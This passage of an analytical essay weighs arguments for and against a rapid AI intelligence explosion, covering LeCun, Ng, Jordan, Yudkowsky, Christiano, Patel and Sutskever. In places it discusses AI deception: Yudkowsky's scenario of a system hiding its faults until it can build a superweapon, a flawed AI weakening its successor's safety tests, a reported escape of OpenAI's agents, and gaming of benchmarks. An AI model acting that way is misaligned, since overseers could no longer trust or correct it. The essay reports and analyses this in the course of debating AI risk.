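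Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so easy improvements to those abilities may have gone unmade. AI companies look for such improvements all the time, because they can sell the result. Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence turned out to be general. People evolved to chip flint and outwit each other, and the same brains could build nuclear plants. Christiano's argument seems stronger, at least for abilities that companies already measure and want. Skill at AI research is one of these, so it should improve without a huge unexplained leap.

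The disagreement about self-improvement is harder to settle. Christiano pointed out that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next and a tiny, smooth change in how many each neutron produces can completely change the result. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each neutron produces 0.999 on average, almost certainly none remain after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22 million.

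The analogy proves less than it seems to, because AI models can't go through 10,000 generations in a fraction of a second, as neutrons can. In the model of returns to research, too, each doubling is only slightly quicker than the last if r is just above 1. The essay's other objection is that AI has no equivalent of neutrons disappearing. An AI doesn't get worse when its attempts at improvement fail, and it will continue to advance if it succeeds even occasionally.

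Yudkowsky's better argument is that the mediocre stage might be short. He says humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms. By analogy, the mediocre AI might come only a month before the great one. Christiano's argument establishes that the mediocre AI will come first, but not how long before the great one. LeCun's prediction that a cat-level machine will come before a human-level one doesn't establish the length of the gap either.

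Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a bet they could make, on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold in 2025. Reaching silver before gold fits the continuous progress Christiano would expect, but the step took only a year.

### Jet engines

LeCun's favourite example of careful, gradual engineering is the jet engine. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make a turbojet safe. TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, has a longer version. LeCun said Yudkowsky's scenario was like building the first transatlantic jet without any tests, putting a thousand people on board and hoping it didn't blow up. In reality,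 it took decades of fine-tuning to make airliners safe.

In the 2024 podcast he added that nobody had needed a general principle of turbojet safety, or a separate safety group at General Electric. "A better turbojet is also a safer turbojet," he said, and he thought the same was true of AI. In June 2026 he rejected the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal for a treaty on AI, comparing it to banning jet engines in 1920. In Seoul that October he said that developing AI would be safer than building jets if there were suitable safety standards.

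The history of the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows the process he has in mind. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. The authorities grounded the fleet, and investigators recovered wreckage from the sea. They also put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights. They found that the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and in 1958 the new version began carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

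This method suits most faults in today's AI, such as false answers and badly secured test environments. It works when people survive the failure, notice it and have time to study it before they build the next version. Even then, people can die along the way. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview pointing out that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that led to modern aviation safety. LeCun would say that early AI systems will be too weak for their failures to be catastrophic, but that depends on how quickly they become powerful.

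His account of the industry also leaves out the regulators. Aviation authorities must certify an engine before it carries passengers, and its maker must show, for example, that the casing will contain a broken fan blade. The history of jets therefore supports outside standards at least as well as it supports LeCun's claim to Fridman that AI needs no specific safety provisions. By Seoul, he was making suitable standards a condition. He also doesn't think AI companies have reached the level of engine makers. He told Fortune in October 2026 that many lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, as Forlini reported.

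The comparison with a 1920 ban on jet aircraft is meant to show that an AI treaty would come too early. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so the ban would have covered a machine nobody could build, and it might have prevented something very useful. This objection is sensible if dangerous AI requires ideas nobody has had yet, but much less convincing if the AI agents now in use are early versions of it.

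Rejecting a treaty also makes it harder for LeCun to rely on restraint. In 2023 he told the BBC that advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it’s not safe you just don’t build it" (quoted in Mogg). But he also expects many groups to advance together and copy each other's breakthroughs within months. If one group decides that a system is too dangerous to build, the others can still build it. His advice would work only if the groups agreed to follow it, and a treaty is one way to get that agreement.

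The analogy with jets is least reliable in the case that matters for an intelligence explosion, where the product helps to design its successor. After the Comet failed, people designed the next version. They worked at the same speed as before, and the plane's fault didn't impair their judgment. If an AI system with a hidden flaw writes the training code and the safety tests for the next system, it may pass the flaw on or weaken the tests that would have revealed it.

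Faster progress also leaves less time to fix faults. Suppose again that a serious fault takes 90 days to find and fix. If a new generation of AI arrives every 180 days, developers can repair each one before its successor appears. If AI does the research and a new generation arrives every 30 days, three more will have been built by the time the repair is ready. Unlike an aircraft, an AI might also conceal its faults. Yudkowsky imagines a system with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and must reach 800 to build a superweapon, so its best plan is to seem harmless for the year it needs to get there.

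LeCun could reply that AI can speed up safety work too. In Seoul he said that AI might eventually give the advantage to defenders of computer networks, since they usually have more resources than attackers and can share information more openly. If repairs sped up as much as research did, the 90 days would shrink to 15 and developers would keep pace. But some faults appear only after long use. Each of the two Comets had made roughly a thousand flights before it broke up, and a faster investigation afterwards would not have revealed the cracks any earlier.

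## The argument that worrying about superintelligence is premature

LeCun expects people to have time to correct AI between one generation and the next. Andrew Ng thinks the first dangerous generation is so far off that working on the problem now is a waste of effort. He has said so since 2015, when he compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument depends heavily on when superintelligence will arrive, and in 2026 some well-known observers moved their estimates much earlier.

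### From Mars to Bloomberg TV

In February 2015, the news site Fusion asked Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Ng gave his famous answer for the first time in that interview, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded in hundreds of years, he said, and people there might be dying of pollution, but nobody can usefully work on that today. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

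He also gave a technical reason. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that humans learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He may well have been right, but he could infer little from this about when such ideas would arrive. Two years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and machine translation improved greatly.

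Ng kept using the comparison. At a machine learning conference that December, he talked about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri instead of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). In March 2016 he used the Mars example again, and Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he still saw jobs as the real concern.

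By 2023 the public argument was about extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a former student of Ng's, had signed a statement warning of it in May. In October Ng called the threat overblown, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) records. The US Senate held a forum on AI risks that December, and Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told it that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He illustrated this with an estimate for the next 100 years:

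| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 |
| All three | About 1 in 10 million |

Ng said that the calculation was hypothetical and that some of its assumptions were debatable. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If one system goes rogue because of the way companies train AI, others trained similarly may have the same fault and be less likely to stop it. If the second and third steps each had a 1 in 5 chance once the earlier steps had happened, the total would be 1 in 25,000, which is 400 times higher than Ng's. This estimate is no better than his, but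 it shows how much his result depends on two guesses.

Ng's recent statements are mostly about AGI. In January he complained that AGI had become "a term of hype", because businesses that promise it within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar than the public has in mind (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). He defined it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and proposed a test in which a judge designs several days of work on a computer, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. In February he said that AGI was still decades away (PYMNTS, *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*). In August, on stage with Geoffrey Hinton, he said that people know a great deal about their lives and businesses that AI doesn't, and that he saw no plausible way for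 AI to close this gap "for many decades" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

In September, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) observed in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng's wording had barely changed in three years.

He still thinks, as he did in 2015, that the danger is remote and that talking about it does harm. He used to speak of hundreds or thousands of years and now speaks of decades, but the earlier figures were for AI turning evil and the later ones are for AGI. He has changed his emphasis on jobs, which were his main example of a serious problem in 2015. In August 2026 he said that the story of AI's effect on jobs "gets blown out of proportion", and cited a company survey in which AI had replaced only 1.4 percent of the people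 laid off.

### Attention and motives

Ng makes four claims that can be true or false independently. He says that superintelligence is far off, that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, that focusing on it takes attention away from present harms, and that large AI companies benefit from the alarm.

The claim about attention is partly right. Ng told the Senate that politicians have limited time for AI, and that worrying about catastrophe may distract them from risky products already on sale. He also said that some students were avoiding the field because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. But governments can deal with more than one problem. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control in the same paragraph as cyberattacks and disinformation. Listing risks together is easy, though, and the regulators who enforce the law still have to decide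 where to spend their time.

Ng claims that big companies stoke fear to get rules, such as licensing requirements, that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Large companies can afford to comply, but start-ups and developers of free, open-source models may not. He would rather regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, than the underlying technology. He also used this distinction in 2024 to argue against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

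That is a good reason to read a proposed rule carefully and ask whom it would hurt, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there were no AI companies to protect. Ng himself told the Senate that some of the people spreading these fears are sincere. The latest wave of alarm began when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, which is an unlikely start for an industry campaign. Constantin's outlet looked into the posts that followed and found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating.

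### When preparation should start

Stuart Russell answered the Mars comparison in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He said that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

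Ng could fairly reply that astronomers can calculate the impact date of an asteroid they have found, while the arrival of superintelligence is a guess. Russell's other reply is harder to answer. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Ng's Mars comparison sounds convincing because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable.

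His point about timing is a subtraction:

latest start = arrival date − time needed to prepare

If superintelligence arrives in 2300 and preparing for it takes 25 years, the work can wait until 2275, and Ng is right. If it arrives much earlier, the work can be put off for far less time.

| Superintelligence arrives | Latest start if preparation takes 5 years | Latest start if it takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
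| 2030 | 2025 | 2005 |
| 2040 | 2035 | 2015 |
| 2060 | 2055 | 2035 |
| 2150 | 2145 | 2125 |

Suppose these eight cases are equally likely. The average arrival date is 2070 and the average preparation time is 15 years, so someone who planned with the averages would start in 2055. That would be too late in five cases, while starting at the end of 2026 would be too late in three.

Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is therefore a reason to start preparing earlier, at least if being late is much worse than being early. To justify waiting, Ng needs to be confident that superintelligence will not come soon, rather than merely think that it will probably come late. In 2015, anyone who took arrival by 2040 seriously and thought that preparation might take 25 years already had a reason to begin.

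The subtraction assumes that people can start useful work whenever they like. Ng denied this in 2015, and he had a point. Nobody then knew what a very capable AI would look like, and work on the wrong design might be worthless. But some early work turned out to be useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way of training AI from people's judgments of its behaviour, and companies later used it to make language models follow instructions.

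Ng doesn't seem to hold the strict version of this claim any more. In his Senate statement he asked the government to fund agencies that would list the steps leading to each possible catastrophe and estimate their probabilities. He also suggested that drug companies starting to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply would be an early warning sign for AI-designed bioweapons. Both are ways of preparing, even if Ng expects them to show that most of the fears are unfounded.

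### Michael I. Jordan's version

The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan, who supervised Ng's doctorate at Berkeley, also calls superintelligence science fiction. He explained why in an interview with the French newspaper Libération, published on 4 October 2026 (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Like Ng, he thinks that talk of superintelligence does harm, especially to young people, and that companies have selfish reasons for it.

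Jordan's reasons differ from Ng's. Ng accepts AGI as a meaningful goal, offers a test for it and says it is decades away. Jordan gives no date because he objects to how people frame the subject. He has criticised even the term "artificial intelligence" since at least 2019, and he prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. A new forecast that might change Ng's mind therefore probably wouldn't change Jordan's.

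Ng and Jordan also suspect the companies of different motives. Ng thinks the companies want rules that keep out competitors. Jordan thinks they want an excuse to give shareholders if they miss a target after going public, namely that they were busy saving humanity. He calls their requests for regulation "theater", but adds that they would like to control how governments regulate them, which is close to Ng's complaint.

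Jordan addresses one argument for superintelligence directly. By his account, Hinton believes that we can reproduce the brain in silicon, make many copies and combine what they learn, and that this will lead to exponential growth. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. That is too sweeping, because AI companies already routinely train a model by running many copies on different data and combining the resulting changes, which works whether or not the model resembles a brain. His doubt about the last step is better founded, since sharing lessons among copies doesn't by itself make growth exponential.

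Like LeCun, he blames bad engineering for the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. If he is right about how AI companies behave, that is a reason to worry about what they build next, whatever people call it.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Ng's premise that superintelligence is far off has become harder to defend. In July 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading AI researchers, told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, and in early 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and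 to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI research depends less on these abilities, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants changes that improve training. He adds that the transformer combined ideas that researchers already had, and that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that keeps trying combinations of known ideas might find many more such advances.

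This argument is strong, but a computer can often check a proof quickly, while testing a new way of training a large model may require slow, expensive experiments that the simple model of the loop leaves out.

Patel's argument also exposes a gap in Ng's. Ng says AGI is decades away because AI would have to do everything people can do, including learning to drive, but a self-improvement loop requires only AI that is good at AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, Patel agreed that current models lack learning abilities that ordinary jobs require. He could accept that every current model would fail Ng's test and still expect an intelligence explosion, because he thinks automated researchers will supply the missing abilities.

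In late 2025, Ng told NBC News how complex the recipes for training AI are and "how manual AI training is today", according to the newsletter 7wdata. This objection is more relevant than the one about driving because it concerns AI research itself. But it describes the work as it was in 2025, and the leading companies are trying hard to automate it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has not moved as far as Patel. On 27 November, Patel (2026) hosted him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of computers, would keep the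 feedback going long enough to make AI vastly more efficient, but he thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence either way.

These are personal judgments, and Patel's changed by several years in about three months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) concludes that the year's evidence has not settled the dispute over whether AGI will arrive soon. That does little to support Ng's advice to wait, which requires confidence about the date.

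Erdil is more sceptical than Patel, so his forecast is a fairer test of that advice. If full automation comes in 2040 and preparation takes 15 years, work should have begun in 2025. Erdil also sees up to a one-in-five chance that the explosion comes before 2029, which would leave about two years. He thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a plan for superintelligence and doesn't have one.

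## Evidence from model failures: LeCun on the limits of language models

Ng expects AGI to take decades, while LeCun's doubts about today's AI are more technical. He believes that large language models are the wrong kind of machine, and that no amount of extra data or computing power will bring them to human level. "Absolutely no way," he told the Big Technology Podcast, where he also called the idea of "a country of genius in a data center" complete BS. If he is right, language models can't do the research that would start an intelligence explosion, so it can't begin until somebody invents a replacement for them.

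On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun said that language models can understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan only in a primitive way, if at all. He blames the way they write, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. He compares this to answering an easy question while concentrating on something else.

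### Errors that multiply

His best-known argument is that a machine of this kind will sooner or later go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1 percent and n at 100, this comes to about 37 percent. For 1,000 tokens it is 0.004 percent. A better model only delays the decline. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the figure is about 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.004 percent for 10,000.

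The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, whatever came before it, and that one wrong token ruins the answer for good. LeCun told Fridman that independent errors were "a very strong assumption", but still concluded that the drift is exponential.

A single token is often neither right nor wrong. In a review of the interview, the software company Lokad imagines asking a language model whether Laplace was a great mathematician and telling it to answer as an opinionated Frenchman would. An answer that begins "No, absolutely not" looks like a mistake until it goes on to say that he was the greatest of his time.

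Tokens also differ in importance. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and argue that most serious errors occur in those tokens. If only those tokens can go wrong, a 1,000-token answer has 90 risky ones and is right 40 percent of the time, but a 10,000-token answer has 900 and is right only about 0.01 percent of the time. To avoid this exponential decline, they also have to assume that the number of important decisions grows more slowly than the text. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

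Dependence between errors can also support LeCun's argument, because a model's mistakes become part of the input for later tokens and can make further errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. If each earlier error adds one percentage point to the risk at every later token, a 100-token answer that would otherwise average one error averages about 1.7. Ordinary generation cannot delete the early mistakes, a weakness that *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) tries to remove by letting a model correct whole segments.

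Letting the model correct its errors makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model with a 1 percent error rate works in steps of ten tokens, checks each step, and rewrites any that fail until they pass. The check never rejects a good step but misses some bad ones.

| Bad steps that the check catches | Chance that 100 tokens are right | Chance that 1,000 tokens are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
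| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a check catches 90 percent of bad steps, the model writes only about 9 percent more text, plus whatever computation the checking requires. The chance of success still shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, so LeCun's argument holds in a weaker form. How long an answer the model can get right depends on how well it, or something else, detects its mistakes. A model that checks its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made the error.

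Developers have several ways of doing this. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that lets a model choose earlier tokens again, which lowers the error rate but takes more computation. A simpler method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues report that this raised scores on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 points. This method works when separate attempts fail in different ways, but not when the model lacks a fact and gets it wrong every time.

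Since late 2024, companies have also sold reasoning models, which write a long draft and often correct it before they answer. These models weaken another of LeCun's objections, that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token no matter how hard the question is. As Lokad pointed out, a model can use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens.

LeCun replies that such systems are no longer what he was criticising. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he says that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" and perform "a very primitive form" of search. He would prefer a machine that searches among abstract ideas and then puts the result into words. That might well be more efficient. But AI companies have no reason to stick to pure language models,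 so we can't infer much from the limits of pure ones about what the companies can build.

### What a child sees

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He compares the text available for training a model with what a child has seen by age four. His figures have changed a lot, and the newer ones come from a talk in Paris in July 2026, which The Next Web reported in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

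| | LeCun in March 2024 | LeCun in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public text on the internet | 2 × 10^13 bytes | about 10^14 bytes |
| Time a person would need to read it | 170,000 years | about 400,000 years |
| Visual data a four-year-old has taken in | 10^15 bytes | about 10^14 bytes |
| Child's data divided by text | 50 | 1 |

In 2024, LeCun calculated the child's data from 16,000 waking hours and an optic nerve carrying 20 megabytes a second. The new figure implies about 1.7 megabytes a second, close to a lower estimate that *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* had found when checking his sums. So the child no longer has 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun's argument now depends on the kind of data. Video shows how objects move, fall and break, and children learn from it without anyone labelling it.

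Bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned from sight compared with text. Much of what the eye sends to the brain repeats what it sent a moment before, whereas text is a summary that somebody thought worth writing down. Fridman suggested that a model could learn about gravity from enough jokes about broken cups. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn never appears in text, because people don't need to tell each other what everybody knows.

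Lokad's counterexample is people blind from birth, who get none of the visual data but can be highly intelligent. LeCun answers in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that blind children learn through touch. That is reasonable, but it also means intelligence doesn't require video in particular. LeCun went further when he told Fridman that intelligence must have some grounding in reality, but that the reality could be simulated.

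### JEPA and AMI Labs

If text is not enough, the obvious alternative is to train AI on video. LeCun and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to do this by training models to predict the missing parts of images and videos, and he calls the result a complete failure. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible picture. When a camera pans across a room, a model can't infer the texture of the carpet from the earlier frames, so if it has to predict every pixel, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

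His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns each video frame into a fairly short list of numbers that represents the scene. The predictor takes the current list and a possible action and predicts the next list. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoder can leave out the carpet and keep what helps with prediction, such as the position of a moving ball. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and volume without following individual molecules.

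The encoder could cheat by producing the same list for every frame, which would make prediction easy and useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, prevent it with a simple training rule. The system minimises

(predicted list − actual list)² + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the lists for different frames depart from a bell-shaped distribution, and λ sets its weight. The result is a small working version of the planner LeCun described in 2024, without the guardrails. Its only objective is to minimize the distance between the predicted outcome and a picture of the goal.

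LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large, ready-made vision systems. But it has been tested on simple tasks, such as pushing a block into place or moving a cube with a simulated robot arm. It also has its own problem with compounding errors. Maes and colleagues explain that prediction errors accumulate as the system plans further ahead, so it carries out only the first few actions, observes the result and makes a new plan. LeCun's favoured design therefore limits the build-up of errors much as a reasoning model does, by checking along the way.

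LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue this work at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs). AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and hopes to apply world models to factories, robots and healthcare. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says the company's first commercial product is about five years away.

AMI Labs promises open publications, but most of the published evidence for its approach comes from LeCun's work with university colleagues. The LeWorldModel paper lists New York University, Brown, Samsung and the Montreal institute Mila, but not AMI. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown posted in October. By their account, it shows a small model forming a better picture of the world than a language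 model 660 times its size. LeCun said in July that AMI's own video models can already detect impossible events on screen. Outsiders can't easily judge such claims. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives AMI as its main example of a company that discloses little.

Independent research supports the basic idea. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites evidence that predicting representations gives better information for choosing actions than reconstructing pixels does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by 蒋 in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), says nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. If LeCun is right about JEPA, he will have removed one of the obstacles he says stand in the way of human-level AI.

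### Mathematics and vision in 2026

LeCun said in 2024 that language models "can't really reason", but mathematics now provides the clearest evidence against that claim. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. A computer formally checked the argument.

OpenAI's AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, and that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages. At around 500 tokens a page, that is more than half a million tokens. Even if only one token in 100,000 went wrong, LeCun's formula would give a proof of that length about a 0.3 percent chance of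 being right. At a 1 percent error rate, the chance would be about 1 in 10^2,500. The formula evidently doesn't describe how AI does mathematics.

LeCun accepted part of this in Seoul in October, when he exempted mathematics and software from his verdict on today's AI, as 박 reported. The exemptions fit his own principles, since he noted in the conversation with Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so an AI can rate its own attempts. In the table above, these are the fields where a check can catch nearly every bad step. Still, this is a large concession, because in 2024 he had called the reasoning of language models "very, very primitive" and blamed their design.

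LeCun's case is stronger on vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

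This fits LeCun's complaint that a system can seem brilliant and then fail because nobody trained it on one particular version of a question. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. But Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so their test is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how often models fail in everyday use. A model that misreads a picture also doesn't necessarily misunderstand physics.

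Results on text-only questions about everyday situations give LeCun less support. SimpleBench has more than 200 such questions, including trick questions about space and time, and nine ordinary people averaged 83.7 percent. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but it has crossed that out. If common sense about the physical world were mostly missing from text, models should do much worse.

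In his July talk LeCun offered a more practical test. He said there were no domestic robots, no Level 5 cars (which could drive themselves anywhere a person could), and no machines that could do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. He seems to be right so far. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, but only in areas and conditions their operators have chosen. But there are other explanations for the delay. Karpathy attributes it largely to the work of making a system reliable enough, and Lokad argues that movement is hard to engineer because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect it. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which suggests that much of the skill is inherited rather than learned from watching the world.

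### AI research without physical skill

None of the tasks in LeCun's July challenge is part of AI research. An AI that can't load a dishwasher could also still get some of the grounding that LeCun thinks intelligence needs. For example, a coding agent changes a program, runs it and sees what happens, which is a way of learning from the consequences of its actions outside the physical world.

Physical understanding would matter more if the intelligence explosion depended on new chip factories, power stations and robots. LeCun's evidence is therefore stronger against a rapid transformation of the whole economy than against an explosion driven by software alone.

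Even within software, some research is hard to check, because a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one. LeCun's worry about memory could matter here too, since a system running a long research project has to remember what it learned from its failures. Sutskever has a similar worry about how poorly models generalize.

LeCun expects AI to help with science. He told Manyika that for a long time it will work like a staff of diligent research assistants, and that people will still decide what it works on even if it becomes better than they are at research. Research could go much faster under this arrangement. If choosing directions takes 10 percent of a research project's time, and AI makes the other 90 percent a hundred times faster, the project would go about nine times as fast, and three years of progress would take about four months. That would meet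 Chan and colleagues' threshold for an intelligence explosion.

As long as people did that 10 percent themselves, and no faster than before, the speed-up would stay below tenfold, so it wouldn't lead to the runaway growth that Good imagined. But LeCun also says human-level AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Assistants that are already very good at mathematics and programming could help find them, including the ones that JEPA needs.

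## Evidence from model failures: Sutskever on the return to research

Ilya Sutskever helped create the language models that LeCun wants to replace, and he expects them to keep improving. But he thinks they learn far less efficiently than people do, and that researchers don't yet know how to fix this. If an AI must learn as well as a person before it can take over AI research, the intelligence explosion can't start until someone solves this problem. Sutskever explained his view to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published on 25 November 2025.

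### Back to research, with bigger computers

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into three periods, give or take a few years. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas and looked for interesting results. From 2020 to 2025, they mostly scaled up a single recipe, pre-training, with more data, more computing power and bigger networks. He says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

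Scaling took over because its results were predictable. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers train it with more computation, C:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

A hundred times as much computation cuts the error by only about 21%, but GPT-3 used more than a hundred times as much computation as GPT-2 and was far more useful. Sutskever says companies loved the recipe because they could spend money on it at very little risk, whereas a research project might find nothing. Soon everyone was doing the same thing, and there were "more companies than ideas".

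He gives two reasons why this period is ending. Pre-training needs huge amounts of data, and the supply is finite. Computers are also so big now that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he agrees it would make a difference. The formula can't show how much such an increase would change, because it predicts a model's error and not what the model will be able to do.

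Companies have already moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. Sutskever had read on Twitter that they now used more computation for it than for pre-training. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model makes very long attempts and learns relatively little from each. He would rather ask whether companies could use the same computers more productively.

### High scores and returning bugs

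In late 2025 models were passing very hard tests, yet they had affected the economy much less than their scores suggested. Sutskever gives the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first bug, and it can alternate between the two indefinitely.

Sutskever offers two explanations. One, which he calls whimsical, is that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. He takes the other more seriously. Developers pre-train on all the data they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to choose the training tasks. Because they want the model to score well on benchmarks at release, they may design tasks that resemble the benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to. Patel joked that the researchers were the ones gaming the reward.

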